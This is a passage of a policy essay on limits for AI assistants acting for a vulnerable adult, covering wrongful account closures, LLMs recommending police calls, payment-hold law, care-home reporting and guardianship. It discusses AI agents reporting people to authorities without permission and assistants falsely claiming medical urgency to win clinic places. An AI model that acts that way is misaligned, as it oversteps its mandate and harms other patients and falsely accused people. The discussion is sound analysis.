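Technology companies already act against people they suspect. In February 2021, a San Francisco father named Mark photographed his toddler's genital infection, and a nurse asked the family to send pictures to the doctor. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) reported that his phone backed the photographs up to Google, where software flagged them as child abuse. Google disabled his account two days after he took the photographs, and it also reported him. He lost his phone number and more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs.

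San Francisco police obtained the contents of Mark's account and decided that no crime had occurred. The investigator had trouble reaching Mark to hear his side because Google had cut off his phone number and email address. Mark learned about the investigation in December and sent Google the police report, but the company refused to restore his account. A father in Houston had almost the same experience. Police cleared him after he showed them his messages with the pediatrician, and he did not get his account back either.

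Human review did not prevent either mistake. Google said its reviewers saw no rash or redness in Mark's pictures and found another family video they considered problematic. The reviewers looked for an explanation in the images, but it was in the family's messages to the doctor. In a statement reported by Gizmodo, Google promised to reinstate accounts closed in error. The two fathers could appeal, but evidence of their innocence did not change the outcome.

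Google's report to the authorities should be judged separately from its closure of the account. Federal law requires companies to report apparent child abuse images, and the report sent Mark's case to investigators who could look at the context. EFF, a digital rights group that opposes this kind of scanning, used the closure as its main example of a harm that Google itself chose to inflict, and objected that the company had destroyed the fathers' accounts without due process. A company might reasonably suspend file sharing while police investigate, but it is hard to see how keeping Mark from his old emails protected a child after the police had cleared him.

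The scanning also finds real victims. Google filed more than 600,000 reports in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts. The national center that receives such reports alerted authorities to over 4,260 potential new child victims that year. That total included the sons of both fathers, so a count of victims can include the system's mistakes.

Two known errors are too few to estimate how often Google accuses innocent parents, especially since people falsely accused of child abuse have good reason to keep quiet. According to EFF, LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to European authorities in the second half of 2021, and manual review confirmed abuse material in 31 of them. EFF also cites a Facebook study of 150 reported accounts, which found that 75% had shared images without malice, for instance out of outrage, though some of the images could still have been illegal. These figures show why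 a match is weak evidence of a person's intentions, but they don't measure Google's error rate.

Google later also locked out a developer who had uploaded a widely used set of AI training images without knowing it contained abuse material. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reported that his alert to a child safety organization led to the removal of the images, but that he could not get into his accounts for months.

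### Models that recommend calling the police

Language models can also recommend action against someone without finding that the person has done anything wrong. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested three models on 928 videos from Amazon Ring home cameras. Each model saw up to ten frames from a video and answered separately whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. Each model answered both questions three times per video, giving 2,784 answers per question.

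| Model | Said a crime was happening | Said to call the police |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 | 109 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0 | 1,284 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 337 | 1,237 |

GPT-4's low rate of recommending calls to the police is misleading, because the model refused to answer that question 2,246 times. Gemini never said that a crime was happening and usually gave an ambiguous answer, but it recommended calling the police 46% of the time. People hired to label the videos found a theft or break-in in 39% of them, so the totals for Gemini and Claude do not by themselves show that the models recommended calling too often. Calling can also be sensible without certainty that a crime occurred. However, the recommendations did not reliably depend on what the person had done, and all three models sometimes recommended calling the police after saying that no crime had occurred.

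When Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4 about a crime in a video of a visitor waiting at a door, it described someone checking or reading papers. When they asked about involving the police, it described the same frames more suspiciously, as someone going through what looked like another person's mail. An assistant asked whether to block Paul might likewise describe his message less fairly than one asked what the message says. A designer can reduce this risk by having the system first record what happened, and only then asking it what to do.

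The models' recommendations did not vary with the subject's skin tone, but they were associated with the racial makeup of the neighborhood, which the prompts never mentioned. The models date from 2024, so their error rates should not be applied to current ones. The court in *Re SA* had a psychologist and a sign language interpreter to explain an ambiguous situation. The models had ten still pictures, and a better model would still lack whatever the camera missed. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still uses the visitor at the door as an example of inconsistent norms.

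A newer study found the most bias where evidence was weakest. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested how eleven models prioritized police calls. The average bias linked to a person's demographic details was 0.015 on the study's scale for violent events in progress, but 0.207, about 14 times as large, for ambiguous situations such as loitering or a domestic dispute with no confirmed injury. The 34 largest shifts all came from ambiguous situations. Religious appearance had more than twice the effect of race.

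This gives designers a practical reason to require evidence about someone's conduct, because clear facts leave the models less room to rely on who the person is. Paul's message is much closer to the ambiguous cases. If the assistant has to act on a general impression of him, that impression may depend on his name or how he writes.

### Conditions for restricting Paul

Suppose the assistant has already put Ida's $3,000 payment on hold, and someone using Paul's number starts sending her threats every few minutes. The hold protects her money but doesn't stop the threats, so the assistant may have reason to mute the number. It could do so under six conditions.

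| Condition | How it applies to Ida |
|---|---|
| A named person | Whoever is sending these messages from Paul's number |
| A stated harm | Threats meant to frighten Ida into paying $3,000 |
| A short limit | 24 hours, with no automatic renewal |
| Notice where safe | Ida immediately, and Paul through another number |
| A route of appeal | Ida can unmute the number, and Paul can contact a reviewer without using it |
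| A human decision | Required for a longer restriction or any report about Paul |

Deciding whom to name is the hardest part, because the assistant sees a phone number and may not know who is using it. Its record should describe the sender's conduct without calling Paul a suspect, since he is also a victim if a stranger has taken over his number. Muting the number should still leave the messages where Ida can read them, in case Paul writes that he has his phone back or is in the hospital.

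Stating the harm ties the restriction to evidence that someone can check. "Paul is a bad influence" would not qualify, and neither would Helen's argument about the care home if it merely upset Ida. For a threat that involves no wrongdoing, such as calls that cause severe panic, the assistant might suggest quieter hours or a short mute but should not record an accusation.

A guardian may need seven business days because going to court takes time. An assistant can reach a reviewer much faster, so 24 hours is a reasonable starting limit for a mute, though no study has established the right length. If nobody reviews the case in time, the mute should end. This may expose Ida to a real threat, but the company can reduce that risk by employing enough reviewers. If the mute were extended automatically, people like Paul would stay muted whenever the company had too few reviewers.

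Telling a thief about the restriction could help him find another way to reach Ida. The assistant can therefore delay notice to a suspected person for a stated safety reason, but it should record the delay and give notice once the reason no longer applies. Virginia's exception instead lets a guardian withhold notice from the protected adult if the news would endanger her, but not from the person whose contact the guardian restricts. If an assistant hid a restriction from Ida, it would be hiding it from the person most likely to notice that it is mistaken.

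An appeal should reach someone who did not make the original decision and who can accept evidence from outside the system. The reviewer should speak to both Ida and Paul. Nobody at Google spoke to Mark before closing his account. Paul also needs a way to appeal that still works after the restriction. If the only contact form requires messages from the muted number, he cannot appeal.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) is more permissive about reporting. It argues that AI agents should be able to report wrongdoing, and that digital environments should let them, because laws are weak and digital services have deteriorated. It also argues that these reports must follow principles. Its case is strongest for wrongdoing by organizations, where a report invites an investigation and the organization can usually defend itself. Paul, however, might first hear about a report when an officer comes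 to his door.

A rule that only humans may report also has a drawback if the human in charge is the abuser. If Helen controlled the assistant and were draining her mother's account, asking her to approve a report about herself would be useless. That is a good reason to let the assistant bring its evidence to a reviewer outside the family. The reviewer can then contact Ida and decide whether to report Helen, so the assistant still can't accuse anyone by itself.

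If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the assistant should unmute Paul's number, correct its own record, and tell Ida and anyone else who heard the suspicion that it was wrong. Otherwise his aunt, his grandmother and the bank could keep treating him as a thief even after his calls are restored.

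## Acting on banks, hospitals, care homes and schools

A bank or a hospital can answer a false suspicion much better than Paul can, because it has records, a complaints office and lawyers. But it also serves other people, and an assistant that pushes hard for Ida can take staff time, beds or appointments away from them.

### Six kinds of act

The acts in this table run roughly from the least forceful to the most.

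| Act | Example | Authority it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | Ask a hospital for its visiting hours, or for Ida's test results | None for public information, Ida's for her results |
| Make a request Ida could make | Book an appointment | Ida's |
| Object | Dispute a bank charge or a planned discharge from hospital | Ida's, for this particular objection |
| Ask for a delay | Ask the bank to hold a payment to Paul | Ida's to ask, the bank's to hold |
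| Report misconduct | Tell a regulator that a care home neglects its residents | Ida's, or in narrow cases a human reviewer's |
| Obstruct | Lock staff out of a computer system, or flood a school's phone line | A court's or the institution's own |

Ida can give her assistant only the powers she has herself. She may refuse a treatment, so the assistant may tell the hospital her decision. But she has no right to change her medication chart, so she can't authorize the assistant to change it, however confident they both are that the dose is wrong. The same limit applies to a 15-year-old's assistant at school. It can ask a teacher for more time on an essay, but if the school needs a parent's agreement to move her to another class, it still needs that agreement when the assistant makes the request.

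Even a polite request can leave someone else much worse off. If a hospital keeps Ida for another night so that Helen has time to drive over, a patient in the emergency department may spend that night waiting for her bed. The hospital should make that decision because its staff know who is waiting and the assistant does not.

### What payment law allows

The most developed rules for delays cover suspicious payments. Three models are FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, which covers American brokerage firms; the British power in *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*; and Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025, which the Ministry of Home Affairs explains in *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act*.

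| | US brokerage firms | UK banks | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable belief that someone is financially exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or impaired | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer | Reason to believe that the customer will give money to a scammer |
| Longest period | 55 business days | Until the end of the fourth business day after the order arrives | 30 days, with up to five extensions of 30 days |
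| Who decides | Supervisory, compliance or legal staff at the firm | The bank | The police |
| How the customer can challenge it | The rule sets out no appeal | A complaint to the bank, then to an ombudsman | An appeal to the Commissioner of Police |

FINRA is a private organization that writes rules for brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its rule would apply if Ida asked a broker to sell shares and send the money to Paul, but it would not cover a payment from her checking account. The first hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 if its internal review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also notified a state agency or a court.

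To hold money belonging to a customer aged 65 or older, a firm must suspect exploitation, but it doesn't have to find anything wrong with the customer's judgment. A 66-year-old who knows where her money is going could still wait 11 weeks for it. The firm must tell her about the hold and the reason for it within two business days. A court or a state agency can end the hold early, but she would have to persuade one of them to act.

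FINRA wants to allow longer holds. In August 2026, FINRA (2026) asked the SEC to approve a maximum of 145 business days, or 29 weeks, and a separate hold of up to 10 business days for customers of any age. The SEC had not decided when FINRA published its agenda on October 12. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), which set out an earlier draft, explains that government agencies often don't finish investigating within 55 business days, and that some don't answer firms' requests for an update. In a 2020 survey, about 53% of the firms that responded had been unable to resolve at least one matter within 25 business days, and FINRA estimated that 28% of firms had faced matters lasting more than 50 business days. These percentages count firms, so they don't show how many customers had their money held or how many holds were mistakes.

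Under that draft, a firm could extend a hold beyond 55 days only if it had asked the agency for an update and received no response. An overworked agency would therefore keep an honest customer's money locked up for longer. An unreviewed mute on Paul's number ought to lapse, and it is not obvious why an unreviewed hold should be extended instead. The best argument for extending the hold is that, unlike a delay, a transfer of someone's life savings to a thief is permanent. That is a good reason to hold $300,000 that is on its way to a stranger, but a poor reason to hold money the customer needs to complete a house purchase on Friday. FINRA acknowledges that customers may miss opportunities and may see holds as an imposition on their autonomy, but it could not estimate how large these harms are.

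British banks have far less time and must establish their grounds for suspicion by the end of the business day after they receive the payment order. By the same deadline, they must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything they need from the customer. They may use the delay only to contact the customer or other relevant parties, such as the police, and decide whether to pay.

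*Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, adds that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, because even people with steady habits sometimes do something different. A bank needs an objective factual basis for its suspicion. Once it is satisfied that the payment is genuine, it must send the money immediately instead of waiting for the fourth day. The FCA also thinks banks will probably need to let customers speak to a person, by phone or in a branch.

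If a bank delays an honest payment, it owes the customer any interest and charges that result directly, such as a late fee, but not the profit from a missed investment. Missing a scam can cost it much more, because since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. On a £9,000 payment, a bank might owe about £4,500 if it lets a scam through, but a late fee if it wrongly delays an honest payment. This gives banks a financial reason to delay too many payments.

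Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower after the reimbursement rule took effect than in 2023. Stronger controls had made some payments harder to make, mainly where banks considered the customer or the payment risky, but the evaluation found limited evidence of wider harm. It could not fully separate the rule's effect from other changes, and it covered reimbursement, not the power to delay payments, so it can't show whether four days is the right limit.

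British customers can take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but usually only after the delay has caused harm. In July 2025 the bank Monzo blocked a man's £9,000 payment for building work and released it the next morning. It later paid him £30 because calls with him had cut out. Another customer told the ombudsman that he had spent six hours trying to make an investment, which then went through a day late. His bank, Halifax, paid him £125 for wrongly blocking his online banking but said it had been right to block the payment.

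### Customers who don't believe the warning

Singapore's law deals with people who have heard the warning and want to pay anyway. Since July 2025, its police have been able to order banks to block a person's banking and credit facilities. According to China Daily (2025), the police may do this only after attempts to convince the person have failed. The person can still get money for daily expenses and bills if the police approve it, case by case. Vixio reports that banks that disobey an order face a fine of up to S$3,000.

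The first order and its five extensions can last 180 days in total. The order stays in force during an appeal. The commissioner, who heads the police force that imposed the restriction, decides the appeal, and that decision is final.

The trigger is what the person will do with the money, not whether they are able to decide. On the soft view of paternalism, an adult who understands a risk may take it. A man who thinks he is paying a police officer has not chosen to pay a thief, but his case is harder than that of Mill's traveler, who doesn't know the bridge ahead is damaged. Somebody has already warned this man, and he doesn't believe the warning. His disbelief alone should not count against him, so the police should need evidence of the deception itself, such as a forged badge or a script for fooling the bank.

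A case before the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman shows a narrower response. Staff at an HSBC branch became concerned about a customer, Mr S, and the bank blocked his accounts. Even after meeting the police in person, he did not believe he was the victim of a fraud. The bank then unblocked his current account but kept his savings blocked as a precaution. This gave him back control of his everyday money while greatly limiting how much a fraudster could take.

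Singapore may also put more of the burden on the suspected scammer. The Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026), introduced in August, would amend the act. During the debate, the Ministry of Home Affairs described a 30-day order against suspicious accounts that would have its own appeal channel.

### What Ida's assistant can ask of her bank

In all three models, a bank, a broker or the police decide on the hold, and the customer knows whom to complain about. An assistant can ask for a hold on Ida's $3,000 payment with her permission, but it should leave the decision to the bank. It should give the bank facts such as the new account number, the deadline, the request for secrecy, and whether Ida has spoken to Paul. A bare statement that fraud is 95% likely would be less useful because the bank can't check it. Staff may also mistake one piece of evidence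 for two if the bank's own software has flagged the payment for the same reasons.

Delays can also add up. Suppose the assistant holds a payment for 24 hours, as its mandate allows, and then asks the bank to look into it. Under the British rule, the bank could take until the end of the fourth business day. With a weekend in between, the payment might not go through until nearly a week after Ida first tried to make it. The mandate should therefore limit the total delay the assistant may cause, including delays it asks others to impose. The American and British rules require notice to the customer but not to the person waiting for the money, so somebody should also tell Paul the payment will be late, unless he is the suspect.

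### A care home suspected of neglect

Suppose Ida breaks her hip and spends two months in a care home. Her assistant hears her call for water at 9:00 one evening and again at 9:50. Her pills come late three times in a week, and she mentions a bruise. When the assistant offers to help her complain, she tells it not to, because the night staff might take it out on her.

The assistant can't tell whether this is neglect. The home may have been two people short that week, someone may have brought water while the phone was in a drawer, and her medication may make her bruise easily. If a regulator looks into it, the home can produce its staffing and medication records. But the night nurse is an individual who could lose her job if a report names her, so she deserves the same safeguards as Paul.

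Ida depends on the home far more than on her grandson. She can stop answering Paul's calls, but she will need the staff to help her to the bathroom tonight. Leaving her name out of a report might not protect her from retaliation if she is the only resident who called for water at those times, and any retaliation would harm her rather than the company that made the assistant.

If Ida understands the danger and it threatens only her, the assistant should not report the home without her consent. It can still help her in ways she agrees to, such as asking for her medication record, requesting a visit from her own doctor, looking for a place in another home, or saving a complaint for her to send after she leaves.

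Ida's refusal carries less weight if other residents are in danger. She can give up her own protection, but not the protection of the man across the hall who can no longer speak. The therapist's duty to warn depends on the same distinction. If others are at risk, the assistant should give its evidence to a human reviewer outside the home, who can decide whether to report it and remove details that point to Ida. The assistant should tell her first, because she has to live with the result.

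If Ida can't understand the danger, the decision belongs to someone with legal authority to act for her, such as an agent under a power of attorney. The reviewer may have to step in if that person can't be reached or benefits from keeping quiet, as an heir might if the home's low fees leave more to inherit. The emergency services should handle any immediate threat to her life.

Even a justified report may achieve little at first. In the United States, Adult Protective Services offices investigate abuse and exploitation of vulnerable adults. Their national association told FINRA that financial exploitation cases can take longer than a year. Neglect cases may move faster, but an assistant should not assume Ida is safe once it has filed a report, because she still needs water at 9:00.

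### Whether software should report on its own

In each of these cases a person decides whether to make the report. AI companies have also used people to make similar decisions. Anthropic's staff reviewed the threats that the company passed to the police, and OpenAI's reviewers check a case before a trusted contact is told. A stricter rule would forbid the software to contact any outside body without permission, however serious the wrongdoing seemed.

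One reason for such a rule is that outsiders can manipulate the evidence. An angry relative or a competitor of the home could give the assistant a false story and have it make the accusation, so that no human would have to answer for the lie. An inspector also can't question software the way they would question a nurse. And residents who know their assistant may report things on its own will be more careful about what they say near it.

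Mistaken reports would also look more convincing than they are. If 60 residents of one care home use the same assistant, and it misreads a change in the medication schedule as missed doses, the regulator could receive 60 matching reports in one evening. Reports from 60 relatives who had each noticed a problem would be strong evidence, but 60 reports from the same software are closer to a single report because every copy can make the same mistake.

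The main objection to requiring permission is that the person who must give it may be the wrongdoer. If a care home buys AI assistants for its residents and writes the assistants' instructions, a rule against unauthorized reports would let the home stop them from reporting it. People would also think badly of a human care worker who saw untreated wounds every day and told nobody because the manager had not approved a report.

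If software became more accurate than the average care worker at recognizing neglect, its mistakes would be a weaker reason to stop it from reporting what it finds. Other reasons for restraint would remain, because the regulator would still have nobody to question about a report, and one error could still affect thousands of homes at once.

Much of the conflict disappears if someone authorizes the report in advance. Before a care home installs the assistant, its contract with the developer could name an outside reviewer, list the kinds of danger the assistant must report, and bar the home from changing either. The assistant would have permission to send its evidence to that reviewer, and the home could not withdraw that permission after something had gone wrong. The assistant still would not choose whom to accuse or which agency to call. This arrangement would not cover homes that refuse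 such a contract, though a regulator might reasonably ask them to explain their refusal.

The assistant should also limit the side effects of actions it has permission to take. If Ida asks it to get her a doctor's appointment soon, it might book one at each of three clinics and cancel two on the day. Her request did not authorize it to take those two places from other patients.

### Ten urgent places at a clinic

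The damage is greater when many assistants do this at once. Suppose a clinic has ten urgent places today and eight patients who urgently need one. Forty other patients want to be seen today but could safely wait. If only the eight ask for urgent places, the clinic sees all of them. If assistants for the other 40 also claim urgency and the clinic draws names at random, each of the 48 has a chance of 10/48, so the expected number of urgent patients seen is

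8 × 10/48 ≈ 1.7.

There is also about a 13% chance that the clinic will see none of the eight.

| Patients who could wait but claim urgency | Total claims | Chance for each claimant | Urgent patients expected to be seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 100% | 8 |
| 12 | 20 | 50% | 4 |
| 40 | 48 | 21% | 1.7 |

Each assistant has a reason to make a false claim too. Once 39 of the others have claimed urgency, there are 47 claims for ten places, and the last honest patient has no chance of getting one. A false claim raises that patient's chance to 21%. It lowers the expected number of urgent patients seen only from 1.70 to 1.67, so the assistant could calculate that it had done almost no harm. Together, the 40 false claims take more than six places from urgent patients.

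Honest claims would solve the problem if every assistant knew exactly what counted as urgent. All eight urgent patients would be seen, and two others could have the remaining places. But an honest assistant can still be too cautious. If the assistants give their users the benefit of the doubt and describe 30% of the non-urgent cases as urgent, that adds 12 claims, and the clinic can expect to see only four of the eight urgent patients. The 5% threshold for warning Ida about a payment would be far too low for requesting an urgent appointment, where a false alarm may deprive someone else of treatment.

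Assistants would do less harm if they reported symptoms and let the clinic decide which cases are urgent. A nurse can compare "a fever of 39.5°C for two days" with other cases, but can't do that with the word "urgent". The clinic can then do its own *triage*, ranking patients by need. Suppose a nurse correctly classifies nine in ten urgent patients and nine in ten of the others. On average, the nurse would classify about seven of the eight urgent patients and four of the other 40 as urgent, and the clinic would see about six of the urgent ones.

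That is much better than 1.7, but the nurse now has to check 48 people instead of eight. At ten minutes each, this takes eight hours instead of 80 minutes, and a patient with a dangerous infection could be checked last. The nurse should also speak to the patients themselves where possible, since assistants may learn which answers pass the check. And the clinic should keep a phone line for people who have no assistant, or the fastest assistants will fill the queue before those people can join it.

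If a clinic ignored an assistant because its earlier claims turned out to be false, the next user who really is ill would suffer for claims they had nothing to do with. It would be fairer to charge the company that runs the assistant for each claim that had no reasonable basis.

The company is also best placed to notice the problem early, because the clinic sees 48 separate requests, while a company whose software sent 40 of them can see that those 40 follow from one rule. Before the company lets an assistant claim urgency, ask a bank for a hold or report a care home, it should work out what would happen if every user's assistant did the same on the same day.

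## Who authorises, checks and ends the mandate

A company can predict how its assistants would affect a clinic, but that doesn't entitle it to decide what one of them may do to Ida. Someone has to grant each power, write down its limits, tell the people it affects, review how the assistant uses it, and end it. With a guardian, a court does most of this. An assistant may get its powers when Ida or her daughter Helen taps a button on a setup screen, or from settings an employee chose before either of them saw the product.

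### Three ways to grant a power

| Who grants it | What they can reasonably grant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ida, in advance | Powers over her own money, calls and messages | She may not have understood what she agreed to |
| Helen, for Ida | Only what Ida or a court has authorized Helen to decide | Helen may want too much control, or may be the one taking the money |
| The company, by default | Warnings and other steps that leave every decision with Ida | Ida may not know the setting exists |

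Ida's own consent is the best basis, but a ticked box under 40 pages of terms is poor evidence of it. The company could ask her, with Helen out of the room, to say in her own words what the assistant will do if Paul wants $3,000. If she can explain the payment hold but not the message to Helen, she has consented only to the hold.

Ida should renew her consent every year. But if she can no longer explain the hold by the third year, the power will lapse when she needs it most. She can prevent this by saying at the start that the hold should continue if she becomes unable to renew it. A reviewer from outside the family would then check each renewal in her place.

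Ida is an adult, so being her daughter does not by itself give Helen authority over her bank account. If Helen holds a power of attorney for money, she can turn on the payment hold, but not a feature that reads Ida's mail. The company could send families without such authority to court, but a family that wanted only a payment hold could end up with a full guardianship. A better rule would let Helen turn on a warning and a one-day hold for a few weeks without a power of attorney, provided that someone tells Ida and a reviewer speaks to her.

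A court could also order a protective arrangement for the account alone. This option is becoming available in more states as they adopt the uniform guardianship act. Kansas enacted it with effect from January 2026 (Kansas Legislature, *Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction Act*, 2025), and Idaho's governor has since signed a version (PRIA, *Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act*, 2026).

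### Rules taken from the uniform act

| What the uniform act requires | Equivalent rule for an assistant |
|---|---|
| Anyone seeking full powers must say why less would not do | A request for a stronger power names the milder step that failed, and when |
| A judge granting full powers must make findings that limited ones would not meet the need | A reviewer who did not request the power records a separate reason for granting it |
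| The person must receive notice | No power starts until Ida has heard what it does and how to refuse it |
| Nobody can remove the right to challenge the guardianship or to seek a lawyer | The assistant can't block, delay or read Ida's messages to a lawyer or a reviewer |
| An emergency guardian serves for at most 60 days | An emergency power ends on a fixed date unless someone grants it again |

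The first two rules correct the imbalance in paperwork that makes full guardianships so common. A judge also has to give a specific reason before taking away the right to vote or to marry. Kohn and English call the extra findings a "speed bump" and don't expect them to stop every judge who would rather grant everything at once. According to the National Center on Elder Abuse, the act also includes a model petition and order that make limited powers easier to request and grant. An equivalent setup screen would require a single tap to allow a payment hold and a page of questions to "allow all".

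Requiring a written reason for each power could fail to slow down requests, because an AI assistant can write a fluent justification for any power in a second. The reason should therefore cite something a reviewer can check, such as "Ida paid a stranger on May 3 after the one-day hold ended." Saying that Ida is "increasingly vulnerable to financial harm" would not be enough.

Under Maine's version of the act, a court cannot grant a guardianship unless the person has been properly served with the papers. These must explain what a guardianship would do and that the person may attend the hearing and have a lawyer. Failing to notify the relatives does not stop the court. The petition must name anyone whose contact with the person it seeks to limit, but being named does not entitle them to notice of the hearing. Paul could therefore be named in a petition and know nothing about it, unless he had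 routinely helped Ida with decisions in the previous six months or the judge chose to tell him. A mandate for software should require that he be notified, with a delay if telling him would put Ida in danger.

The court can hold the hearing without the person only on clear and convincing evidence that they have repeatedly refused to come, or that no practicable support would let them take part. It must first try to hold the hearing somewhere convenient or by video. The court's investigator must also explain the case in the way the person understands best and ask what they think of the proposed guardian.

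In Maine, a lawyer appointed for a person in a guardianship case must argue for what that person wants, and may argue for the least restrictive option only if the person's wishes cannot reasonably be established. Under that rule, Ida would have a lawyer whose job was to argue her case even if the lawyer privately thought she was wrong. A company could give its users an advocate on the same terms. But the company should pay for the advocate, whereas Maine's law allows the costs of a guardianship case to come out of the person's own assets.

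Kohn and English argue that guardianship can remove particular rights but not someone's legal personhood, because some rights are beyond the court's power to remove. A designer can build the same limit into an assistant with a list of contacts it is technically unable to block. A thief could pose as a lawyer to get around the assistant, so somebody should verify the numbers on the list. The assistant can still warn Ida about an unfamiliar "lawyer" who asks for gift cards.

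### How Ida ends it

Under the uniform act, a court that appoints a guardian must tell the person how to end or change the arrangement. The person can then request either without following the usual court procedure. If they present enough initial evidence for ending the guardianship, the judge must end it unless someone proves that the grounds for it still exist. Kansas went further and requires courts to appoint a lawyer for an adult who wants a guardianship ended and has no lawyer, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *HB2359* (2025).

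A phone call, a letter or a word to a reviewer should likewise be enough for Ida. If she still has the capacity to grant a power, she can withdraw it without giving a reason. If her capacity is in doubt, the company should have to show that the need continues, rather than Ida having to prove that she has recovered.

Making the mandate easy to cancel also helps thieves, who can stay on the phone while their victim switches off the protection. Ida could guard against this by agreeing in advance that the payment hold will last for 24 hours after she cancels it, while every other power ends at once. If nobody was deceiving her, she would have to wait a day. The assistant must not be able to extend the hold, however suspicious it finds her request. When the mandate ends, the company should tell everyone the assistant had alerted, or the bank may go on treating Ida as a fraud victim.

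### The company's own interests

A company can follow all of these procedures and still choose thresholds that suit itself. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) proposes that companies deploying AI systems should owe the people affected the duties of a fiduciary. It borrows a four-part description of fiduciary relationships from the legal scholar Tamar Frankel. One party offers a useful service that requires expertise. The other entrusts it with property or power, takes on risk by doing so, and would find checking the work too burdensome. Ida's assistant fits this description well, because she has given it access to her bank account and is not going to read its logs every night.

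A fiduciary owes a duty of loyalty, which means putting the other person's interests first, and a duty of care, which requires competence and mostly concerns avoiding harm. Boine puts more weight on loyalty, partly because a claim based on care usually requires an injury. Loyalty requires a fiduciary to avoid conflicts between its duty and its own interests, and between its duty and what it owes to others. It must also disclose relevant information accurately and give up any profit from a conflicted deal. If a bank paid an AI company $50 each time the company's assistant moved a customer's savings into a "protected" account, the company would have to give up the money.

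Conflicts of interest can lead a company to intervene too little or too much. Boine notes that many digital platforms profit from keeping people on them. If Ida talks to her assistant until two every morning because she is lonely, she might be better off phoning Helen, but the company would lose some of her attention, so its product could do too little about her isolation. The same product could interfere too much with her payments, because the company fears lawsuits when money is involved.

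Charging for the product may not solve this. Boine points out that the buyer may not be the person the system is used on, as when a hospital buys software that helps doctors decide about patients. If Helen pays for the assistant, the company has a reason to please Helen.

Boine's proposal creates a problem for protective systems because it counts as beneficiaries both the people who use an AI system and those on whom it is used without their knowledge. If the assistant scans Paul's messages, he might count as a beneficiary, and the company would owe loyalty to both him and Ida in a dispute between them. It seems better for the company to owe loyalty only to Ida and fair treatment to Paul.

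The other difficulty is the duty of good faith, which requires a fiduciary to do what it believes is best for the person. A company may sincerely believe that Ida would be best off if it blocked every payment to her family. The duty of loyalty would stop the company from taking over her account for profit, but not from doing so out of concern for her. Boeglin's later model, an agent under the user's control, partly avoids this problem, though the limits still have to be written down.

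### When the reviews pile up

Someone also has to check that the assistant respects those limits, and there may be far too many cases for that. England has had this problem with its *deprivation of liberty safeguards*, which apply when a hospital or care home confines someone who lacks the capacity to agree to it. According to Walker (2026), in *Rule of law*, the safeguards provide two independent assessors, a representative, and a way to challenge the confinement in court.

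In March 2014 the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Cheshire West* made many more people eligible for the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. The court held that someone who lacks capacity is deprived of liberty if they are under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. This "acid test" covered many people who seemed content where they were. The table combines figures from Community Care's *40 per cent of 2014-15 Dols applications not signed off* and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025* (2026).

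| Year | Applications received | Applications completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 13,700 | 13,040 |
| 2014–15 | 137,540 | 62,645 |
| 2024–25 | 364,900 | 353,935 |

In the last row, councils completed almost as many applications as they received, but they closed 50.3% of the completed ones without any assessment. The official commentary gives no reasons. Some of the people concerned may have died or gone home while they waited, because an application took 126 days on average. Councils met the legal deadline of 21 days in only 21.1% of standard cases, and 118,850 applications were still unfinished at the end of the year.

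Councils granted 97.5% of the applications they fully assessed. That could mean that hospitals and care homes seldom apply without good reason, or that assessors seldom refuse. The remaining 2.5% doesn't show which is true, because it includes cases in which the person had died or their circumstances had changed. HCR Law's *Liberty Protection Safeguards* reports that Stephen Kinnock, the care minister, called the backlog "shameful" and said that many people and their families found the assessments distressing.

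On June 2, 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. The court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) explains that its acid test had gone beyond the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. Assessors must now weigh the type, duration and effects of the restrictions, how staff carry them out, and how normal the setting is. The court also held that someone without legal capacity can validly consent to confinement if they have a basic awareness of their living arrangements and can show whether they are happy with them. If there is serious doubt, nobody may infer consent.

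About 400,000 people in England and Wales counted as deprived of liberty under the old test, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Three members of chambers appear in a landmark Supreme Court decision* (2026). The government expects the number of authorisations to fall significantly in the long term, according to its guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026). The Association of Directors of Adult Social Services hoped this would free resources for the people who need them most. The charities Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society said the ruling "sets us back decades".

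Both reactions are reasonable. A safeguard is not protecting people much if half of their applications end only in a closed file, but a person who drops out of the scheme avoids the delay and also loses the assessors. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of “deprivation of liberty”* (2026), a parliamentary committee's letter to the health secretary, asked how the government would prevent rushed assessments of "valid consent". According to the guidance, understanding someone's wishes may take several visits, and sedatives, fear, pressure or a wish not to be a burden can hide what a person feels.

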